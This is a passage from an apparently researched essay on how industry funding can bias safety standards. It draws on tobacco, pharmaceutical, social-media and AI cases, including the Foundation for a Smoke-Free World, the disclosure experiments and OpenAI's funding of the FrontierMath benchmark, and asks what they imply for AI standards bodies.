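In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, van der Eijk, Bero and Malone examined the Foundation's governing documents and reported several loopholes, especially in the rules on conflicts of interest. As of July 2018, the Foundation hadn't published a conflict-of-interest policy that it couldn't waive. Better rules wouldn't have solved the researchers' other objection, that the Foundation's basic purpose and choice of leader had come out of a private arrangement between the company and Yach, which the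 company paid for.

*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) reports that the agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which generally means moving smokers to less harmful products. It didn't cover broader measures to control tobacco, so a researcher who wanted to study cigarette taxes would have needed other funding. The focus suited a company that sells less harmful products, though it may have been sincere, and many smokers could benefit from switching.

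A 2020 revision changed the description of the Foundation from "free from influence" to "free from improper influence" and stated that it could exchange information with Philip Morris International. Under the new wording, someone had to judge which influence was improper, and outsiders could not easily check that judgment.

Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 items about the Foundation and found strong similarities to earlier industry efforts to shape science. However, they were looking for tactics on an existing list and had no comparison group. Some of what they found, such as preprints and research on a favoured theme, is common among charities not backed by a company.

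In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* published nine papers on the international tobacco treaty, all written by the Foundation's staff or grant recipients. The journal's editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had undeclared financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine papers because of concerns about the editorial process. Legg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether the links affected publication.

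Cohen (2021), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, judged that the Foundation failed published criteria for acceptable industry funding and urged researchers to refuse its money. Cohen had helped write those criteria.

Philip Morris International and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World ended their agreement in September 2023. The company made a final payment of $122.5 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The Foundation's new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). The final payment is the Foundation's best defence, because the company can no longer threaten to withhold money. But Corporate Accountability, a campaign group, argues in *Once a front group,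 always a front group* (2023) that the Foundation remains the company's creation.

The Foundation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking and describes itself as independent. It is still funded mainly by investment returns on the company's money, and received $5,821 in new contributions in 2025, according to Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026). Its grant payments have fallen by more than half since 2022, and Douglas left in June 2025. Expose Tobacco, which opposes the organisation, suggests that researchers may be refusing its grants. The organisation may also be spending more slowly because it has a fixed amount of money.

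### Article 5.3

The main international rule against tobacco industry interference is older than the Foundation. It is part of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a 2003 treaty that 181 countries have ratified. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* credits the industry's internal documents with leading to the treaty. A public archive now holds 14 million of these documents.

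Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary to regulate it, and to do so openly. This approach goes much further than disclosure or a firewall because it is based on the view that the industry's interests can't be reconciled with public health.

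Article 5.3 binds governments, not private standards bodies, so a health ministry could keep its distance from tobacco companies and still rely on a test that their chemists wrote for ISO. The article also leaves room for argument about who represents the industry. Tobacco Tactics reports that even the Foundation presented itself as a supporter of the article.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

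Excluding AI companies from writing safety standards would do much more harm than excluding cigarette makers from health policy. Governments lose little by keeping cigarette makers out, since they want people to stop smoking. AI has large benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work, and the companies that build it know things that drafters need. A standard written without them could block useful systems or test for the wrong dangers.

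The tobacco companies also cooperated to mislead people. In 1977 and 1978 the heads of seven companies set up a joint committee, which endorsed the position that the link between smoking and disease was still a "controversy". Its members agreed to "hold the line" on what they would admit to governments, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. A US court later found that the industry took part in a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

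Nobody has shown that an AI company ran a comparable campaign. Hassabis and Amodei have publicly asked for outside checks that could stop their own companies from releasing a model, which is nearly the opposite of what the tobacco executives agreed to do. Their requests are good evidence that the two industries differ, although outsiders have no archive of AI companies' internal documents to compare with the tobacco files.

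The cigarette test is a closer parallel to AI safety standards than the tobacco companies' conspiracy, because honest engineers could repeat the test's mistake. For example, a chatbot test could produce the same score in every laboratory and still miss harm that develops over weeks of conversation.

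## How can funding shape a text that honest experts write?

Funding can shape a standard without anyone lying. A funder can choose the question or the authors, or supply the data and most of the working hours. Authors may also anticipate what the funder will accept, or hope for more of its money. Researchers have observed some of these mechanisms directly, in agreements, company records and experiments, and inferred others from patterns that could have other causes.

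### Choosing the question

Documents sometimes show that a funder chose the research question. Philip Morris International, for example, tied its Foundation's money to research on less harmful products. More often the evidence is a pattern in what researchers study, such as the focus on single nutrients in company-funded food research.

Social media research has a similar pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. If those ties were unrelated to the choice of topic, about half the articles on each topic should have them. This held for three of the five topics, but ties were unusually common in research on how people share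 misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

This pattern suits a company that would rather blame its users than its design. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede they can't show that funding caused it. Scientists who already study users may find it easier to work with the companies.

In AI, a funder might ask a committee how a chatbot should warn people about its medical mistakes, but not whether the chatbot should give medical advice at all. The committee could then write an excellent standard for warnings without addressing the second question.

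### Choosing the people

The clearest case of a funder choosing people involves heart-rhythm drugs that regulators accepted based on a stand-in measurement and that later proved deadly. Holman and Bruner (2017) trace how that measurement became normal in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and wanted to count deaths, which would take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

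Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. The companies also organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but didn't get to present them. The funded researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels, and scientists without industry money adopted their method too. Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies, so they hadn't needed to change his mind.

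Holman and Bruner call this "industrial selection". A sceptic could still suspect that the money had influenced the researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which that is impossible. It has 20 researchers, who want to know whether a drug is better than no treatment. In fact it is worse, since patients recover 50% of the time without it and 45% of the time with it. The model then works as follows:

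1. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they currently think is better.
2. They revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Their methods differ. One way of counting a "recovery" might make the drug look successful 49% of the time, and another only 42%.
4. Now and then a researcher leaves. A newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy a researcher who runs more trials.
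5. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.

Suppose two researchers using different methods each run 75 trials, and the company pays one of them to run 100 more. That researcher now produces 175 of their 250 results. A newcomer who chooses a method in proportion to its share of the results would copy the funded one 70% of the time, instead of 50%. Over many rounds the funded method spreads, because its users produce more of the evidence and train more of the next generation. This happens without anyone altering a result or considering the money in their reasoning.

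In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made them less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no such effect because the company had no reason to favor one over another.

Public money could add to the problem. In one version of the model, a public agency supported every researcher who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher who ran 60 trials unaided and 20 with company money would therefore get public money as well. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when deciding whom to support.

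The model shows that selection alone can bias a field, but not how often it does. The researchers in the model never question their own methods, whereas many industry-funded cardiologists helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) consider weakening the effect of selection by awarding research grants by lottery, which can't favour a method. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval rules already limit industrial selection by reducing the diversity it depends on. A safety standard would do something similar by fixing one test method. But if the funders had helped to select the standard's authors, it might fix the method the funders preferred.

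### Nine experts and one limit

Selection can have the same effect on a single committee. For example, nine honest experts might have to decide how often a product may fail a safety test. One would allow a failure rate of 1%, the next 2%, and so on up to 9%. If they adopt the median view, the limit is 5%.

Now suppose a funder supports only the experts who would allow 5% or more. Five remain, and their median, 7%, becomes the new limit. Suppose also that four products fail the test 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of the time. Two meet the first limit, and three meet the new one. The product that fails 6% of the time now counts as safe, although neither the product nor any expert's opinion has changed.

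An investigator who compared the five experts' votes with their earlier writings would find nothing wrong. To see the tilt, the investigator would have to compare the five with the four experts the funder left out. A 7% limit might even be better than 5%, but the funder would have picked the same five people whichever limit was better. Their selection shifted the result only because the experts disagreed. If all nine had favoured 5%, choosing among them would have changed nothing.

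Experts also choose who funds them. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for either side or the court, 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, none would work only for the prosecution, and 42 refused such cases altogether. On average, the 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140.

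A company-funded standards body could lose its likely critics in this way even if it invited everyone. If the experts who would allow only 1% and 2% refused to take the money, the median of the remaining seven would be 6%. Researchers who boycott an industry-funded body may have good reasons, but their absence can make its standards more lenient.

In social media research, most company support goes to a small share of researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted how many years each of 1,210 authors had received funding from a company or collaborated with it, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of those years. Authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a tie to a company. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who were already successful.

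### Supplying the data

Control over data is easier to observe, because agreements or datasets often show evidence of it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between Meta and outside academics to study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer who oversaw the project called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which became known only later. Those measures reduced the amount of harmful content, so even an honest analysis would have found less of it than usual.

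In a more recent project, four laboratories receive data about teenagers' use of Meta's platform but may not ask for the specific content the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that such content mattered. Content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. Protecting minors' privacy may be a good reason to withhold this material, but without it the outside laboratories could do careful work and still miss the harm.

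A company can leave out data unintentionally. An earlier Meta dataset lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known, and researchers had written several papers before anyone noticed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta had left them out deliberately.

AI companies have similar control over evidence because they hold the most capable models, much of the computing power needed to test them, and the records of what has gone wrong in use. Suppose a committee is deciding which incidents companies must report. A company has recorded 1,000 incidents and shares the 50 that its staff consider serious. The committee can't tell whether the other 950 would have justified a broader rule.

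### Supplying the working hours

Whoever has time to write the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue about. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a large imbalance in hours, but its effect on the wording is mostly inferred.

Suppose all nine experts sit on the committee, but the funder pays the five more lenient ones to attend, so they come to twice as many meetings as the other four. If each expert's view is counted once for every meeting they attend, the median is 6%.

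Experts who spend more hours on a standard may also know more about its subject, which could improve the text. Extra hours don't guarantee that a sponsor gets the text it wants, as tobacco companies found with the American ventilation standard.

### Anticipating the funder and hoping for more money

Knowing who hired them can shift some experts' judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The "prosecution" experts tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would give a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts.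 The experts hadn't chosen their side, so self-selection can't explain the difference.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the gap was wider on the less standardised of the two scoring tools. Their own experiment gave a weaker result. In it, 159 German psychologists and psychology students assessed an allegation of child sexual abuse, and which side had supposedly hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found it. But participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations didn't significantly reduce this tendency.

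Standards committees usually don't have two declared sides as a court case does, so the experiments are direct evidence of loyalty to a client but only indirect evidence that drafters anticipate what a funder will accept. They do suggest examining the evidence a standard cites as well as the limits it sets. A committee might reach the same limit whoever paid but cite different evidence for it, and that evidence could influence the next revision.

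The wish for renewed funding is even harder to observe, because outsiders can see how funders behave but not what authors decide to leave out. Winkle, one of the two enthusiasts for the quick heart-drug tests, later identified a risk of deadly side effects and began much more rigorous studies. Drug companies then cancelled his contracts, according to an account that Holman and Bruner cite. His colleagues had reason to take note, but we can only guess whether any of them softened a finding as a result.

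Access can create the same incentive as money. In an article on tech research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. They suggest that fear of losing official access may discourage scientists from publishing work based on data they collected independently. An AI evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model faces a similar risk.

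### Evidence from AI policy

Two studies have looked for industry influence on AI policy. Both concern regulatory capture, and neither compares the text of a safety standard with what its funders wanted.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. The interviewers presented a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards some risks and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

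A former congressional staffer described something very close to industrial selection. The staffer said companies could support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their view. Another interviewee said that academics' dependence on companies' computing power could favour research useful to those companies. One expert suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

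Even so, most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that the rules would be too weak. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors, as Cohere now complains the leading American laboratories are doing.

Wei and colleagues found some of these experts through their own contacts and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The list of mechanisms they showed people may also have prompted some of the answers. The interviews record what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, when no rules for general-purpose AI were being enforced in the United States, the UK or the EU. They can't show that any of these channels changed a policy.

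*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles most often described attempts to shape public debate, or companies evading or stretching existing law.

The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from stories they had shared among themselves, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The two figures can't both show how common lobbying is, and a news agency may rarely report on it even when it is routine.

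Recognising a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but that doesn't show that another team would have chosen the same codes.

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their counts alone can't justify that, since they acknowledge that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list of capture mechanisms is more useful than the counts. It includes industry consortia that dictate practices without involving other affected groups. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would fit that description if its founders excluded outsiders from the drafting.

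### Could drafters do without the companies?

Excluding industry would remove many of these routes of influence, but drafters who had never run a frontier model might demand a month of testing for every minor update, or choose test questions whose answers the models had already seen in training. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, who in AI are often dominant companies with a stake in the answer.

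Critics of industry influence largely accept this. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation between companies and universities, because collaboration can provide data that academics couldn't otherwise get.

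The need for expertise justifies some of the companies' roles better than others. Drafters need the companies' data and some of their engineers' time, but they don't need the companies to choose the question or decide which outside experts get paid.

Finding outside experts may be difficult, though. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that a large share of a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, said they had been affiliated with DeepMind at some point. In social media research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at least four in five prominent papers had an author, editor or reviewer with company ties. If AI safety is similar, a ban on everyone with past company ties would exclude many of the people best able to challenge a company's account of its own systems.

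## Do disclosure and an independent convener remove the bias?

Disclosure and an independent convener both make sponsorship bias easier to catch, but neither removes it. Readers often fail to correct for a conflict of interest they know about, and some advisers give worse advice after declaring one. A formally independent convener can still depend on its funders' money, data or attendance.

### What declaring a conflict does to advice

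*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment on disclosure, which used jars of coins to test whether people are better off when they know that their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details.

The 147 participants were students, divided into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The remaining advisers earned more when their estimator guessed too high, and for half of them, the estimator saw a note in large type under the advice disclosing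 this incentive.

The average jar held $18.16.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

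Disclosure made the advice more biased. Advisers suggested values for the jar that were $3.32 above their own private estimates when their conflict was hidden, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Disclosure made estimators stray about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, although the drop in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

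Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin-jar experiment. Most people underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second experiment used four local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average and whose prices people estimated more accurately. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. A later repeat of the house experiment found the same inflation in the advice but little sign that people's estimates became less accurate. The evidence for an effect on advisers therefore seems stronger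 than the evidence for harm to the people they advise.

The effect of disclosure on advisers depends on who they are. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds people of the norms of their role. It tended to make ordinary participants' advice more biased when they played financial advisers, a role they associated with self-interest, and less biased when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, whose norms often put the client first, disclosure typically reduced bias.

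This is the best evidence for disclosure, and it's relevant because standards committees consist of experts, not students. But an AI company's engineer on a drafting committee has an employer to serve, rather than a patient as a doctor does, so it's hard to say which norm a declaration of interest would bring to mind. Disclosure might increase advocacy on a committee that expects its members to act as company delegates, and reduce it on one that expects independent judgement.

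Declaring a conflict face to face also creates social pressure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Without any recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less. Passengers didn't want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was biased.

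When a committee member announces, "I should say that I work for Google," and then objects to a clause, the disclosure could similarly make other members more likely to go along with the objection. In a related laboratory experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser personally disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when they learned of it from a third party. A convener could easily reduce this effect by sending round a list of everyone's ties before the meeting and letting members reconsider their decisions privately afterwards.

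In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that competition for clients may make it unnecessary. Most standards bodies face little such competition.

### Whether readers correct for a conflict

Drafters of a standard mostly meet company influence on paper, in the studies they cite. Experiments on how experts read such studies disagree.

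The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study in which Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Each doctor read three. The trials varied in quality, and the summaries named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. At the same level of quality, the doctors found company-funded trials less credible and were less inclined to act on them.

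Two other experiments didn't find this. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports that disclosing company funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial, even though they were critical of the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

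The most realistic test took place at a working medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 838 reviewers of papers submitted between 2014 and 2018. For each paper, only some reviewers received the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. If the declarations mattered, those reviewers should have marked down papers with conflicts.

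In a trial by John and colleagues, telling reviewers about conflicts of interest did not lead them to score the affected papers lower. On a five-point scale, papers with declared conflicts averaged 2.96 from informed reviewers and 2.85 from uninformed ones, a difference of 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26). The journal's editors had said it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper, so the trial was easily large enough to detect a difference that mattered. The reviewers nevertheless said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them.

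This result calls for caution because the journal counted government and university grants as interests to declare, and only 115 of the 525 papers with declarations reported commercial funding. Reviewers have little reason to mark down a paper because a government funded it. Among the 115, the difference was still close to zero (0.03, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30), but John and colleagues caution that they didn't design the trial to compare types of funder.

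The way people encounter a disclosure may explain much of the disagreement. The doctors in Kesselheim's study read three summaries in a row with different funders, which made the funding stand out. A reviewer usually has one long paper and no instructions about what to do with a declaration. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many laboratory studies that favour disclosure make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, whereas bias in medicine is usually subtler.

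Some disclosures even add to a funder's credibility. Sah and colleagues found that men were more likely to choose surgery for early prostate cancer when a surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery (74% against 65% in a randomised experiment with an actor playing the surgeon). The men took the admission as a sign of expertise. A standard that thanks Anthropic for technical advice might reassure readers in the same way.

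It's also unclear how much readers should discount a company-funded trial. The trial may be excellent, but readers can't tell from its funding statement whether the company left others unpublished. Kesselheim and colleagues thought disclosure was important but put more weight on publishing full results, trial plans and data.

Discounting for sponsorship bias works even less well for a finished standard. A doctor who distrusts a trial can wait for another. But if a committee funded by AI companies allows products to fail 7% of the time, a sceptical reader can't apply a 5% limit instead, and a product that fails 7% of the time still counts as safe.

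The stronger case for disclosure is that it lets other people investigate. Most of the medical and nutrition research on sponsorship bias sorts studies by their declared funders, and would have been nearly impossible without those declarations. John and colleagues point out that editors can send a paper with a declared conflict of interest for extra checks, and that researchers who know they must declare a tie may decide not to form it. Sah adds that this deterrent works best when people know about the obligation before they take the money. An AI standard would benefit in the same ways if its convener published who paid, who drafted which clause and what data each company supplied, early enough for someone to check before a regulator adopted the text.

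### FrontierMath

Disclosure can come late, as it did with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier leading models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). That same day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Previous versions hadn't mentioned the company.

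The acknowledgement left out the most important facts. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor on the project complained about the secrecy and passed on a rumour that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed the rumour. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests.

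The public didn't learn until December that OpenAI was involved, or until January that it owned the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know either. Most of the more than 60 contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post as reported by The Decoder. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

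OpenAI and Epoch share responsibility for the incomplete disclosure. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it in public. But Epoch concedes that it was free to tell every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and didn't do so systematically. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage is less clear. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong replied that a developer with the answers doesn't need to train on them to benefit. It can run the test on every experimental version of a model and keep whatever changes raise the score, which its competitors can't do.

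*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that when Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored below the 25% that OpenAI had announced. The lower score could have innocent causes, although it looks suspicious. According to BusinessGhana, the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch had used a different selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access inflated its score.

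Epoch promised to make industry funding and data access public, and to tell future contributors about both before they start work. It has largely done so. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) carries a notice about OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, and discloses that Epoch invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares. The page gives amounts for most large donations, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for the company contracts. Epoch says most of its income is grants and donations, so it could probably survive without OpenAI, but outsiders can't calculate how much it would lose.

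One of OpenAI's 2026 contracts was for an audit of the FrontierMath data. In June, Epoch released a corrected version after an audit, probably the same one, found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking hardly changed. Full disclosure of the funding in 2024 wouldn't have revealed any of those errors, and the funder apparently paid to look for them.

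FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a safety standard could easily rely on a benchmark produced in the same way. Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to write tests that the labs can't see in advance. For two months, outsiders wrongly assumed that FrontierMath met this condition.

### The National Academies and the Sackler donations

A convener from outside the industry should be a stronger safeguard than a funding statement, but even one that looks highly independent can accept money from a company's owners. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that advises the government, and most of their budget is federal money, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group. Between 2000 and 2017 they also accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, the owners of Purdue Pharma. KFF Health News' *Owners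 Of Opioid Maker Gave Millions To Body Advising Govt* summarises the *New York Times* investigation that drew wide attention to the gifts in 2023.

Critics pointed to two pieces of the Academies' work. A 2011 report estimated that 100 million Americans suffered from chronic pain, which proved far too high. Drug companies used the estimate in their sales campaigns, and it influenced the Food and Drug Administration's approval of at least one powerful opioid, according to the *Times* article archived by News Sniffer. In 2016, months after a $10 million Sackler donation, the Academies chose a committee to advise the same agency on opioids. Senator Ron Wyden objected to some members' links to opioid makers. The Academies replaced four people before the study went ahead, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*.

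The National Academy of Sciences replied in its *Statement on New York Times Article Regarding Sackler Family Donations to NAS* (2023) that it had never spent Sackler money on its opioid studies and had frozen the funds in 2019. Until then, the donations had supported scientific events, research and awards.

There are reasonable grounds to doubt that the Sackler family bought a particular conclusion from the National Academies. The family's donations were small compared with the Academies' mostly federal budget, so the Academies could risk annoying the Sacklers. The committee that began work after the largest gift also urged the FDA in 2017 to give more weight to opioids' harm to the wider public. Purdue, the family's company, had little reason to welcome that advice.

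The reply is less convincing about how the Academies chose their experts. In April 2023, more than 75 of their members, including eight Nobel laureates, asked how people whose nonprofits relied heavily on Purdue's money had ended up on committees advising the government (*Members press National Academies on Sackler donations*, Becker's Hospital Review). Those experts may have sincerely believed that doctors were undertreating pain. This could be industrial selection, which requires no pressure from a convener's donors, so refusing the Sacklers' $19 million would not have prevented it.

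The donations weren't entirely secret, either. In 2017 The Progressive reported, citing the Academies' annual financial report, that they had received at least $14 million from the family. But few doctors reading advice about painkillers would have thought to check that report.

In 2024, the National Academy of Sciences asked a court in Washington to change the terms of its Sackler family gifts so that it could spend the money on other scientific work, according to The Culture Newspaper. The academy's president, Marcia McNutt, said the Sackler name had made the original purposes impossible to carry out. A spokesperson for one branch of the family said it would have supported the change. A convener that accepts a gift with conditions may need a court's approval to change them years later, even when the donor doesn't object.

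### What a convener can't do without

A convener can be formally independent in who governs it and who approves its text, yet still have much to lose if a funder left. The National Academies could have managed without the Sacklers, but the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World initially had only one funder, despite its detailed rules about independence. The International Life Sciences Institute invited academics and officials to its meetings, while food companies provided most of its funding.

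Dependence on a company's money is the easiest kind to fix, since a foundation or a government can provide the funds instead. Dependence on its data is harder to fix. A publicly funded university might still hesitate to publish a clause that OpenAI strongly opposed if the company could withdraw access to its records of what goes wrong in real conversations.

A convener may also need companies to take part. Suppose a charity pays for a voluntary chatbot standard, and five companies with 90% of the market participate. Two of them, with half the market between them, threaten to leave over a strict testing rule. The charity can keep the rule and cover 40% of the market, or soften it and cover 90%. Softening it might protect more people, but the two companies would then have influenced the standard without funding it. The Ditchley Foundation's principles on AI avoided this problem partly because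 they were too general to give anyone a reason to leave.

The Coalition for Health AI, an American nonprofit that develops guidance on medical AI, depends on its members for some of its funding, much of its expertise and the patient data that realistic tests require. Its members include hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. The coalition planned a network of laboratories to evaluate AI products, and in 2024 several Republican members of Congress objected that large, established organisations could end up judging their smaller competitors.

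The coalition has defended itself by pointing to its broad membership, which includes start-ups and patient groups. Its draft rules, published later that year, would make the laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose products they test. That would help a hospital notice a laboratory's commercial tie to a product's maker, but it wouldn't reveal whether the test itself suited the large members. The coalition's advice has meanwhile gained some practical force. In September 2025 it issued voluntary guidance on medical AI jointly with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and a hospital may be reluctant to ignore advice from its own accreditor.

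## Does it help to separate the payer from the people who choose and write?

Separation can help a great deal, at least when someone also checks the work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and measured the effects. The evidence about people who write standards is weaker and comes mainly from individual cases.

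### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit.

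Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these rules achieved little. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

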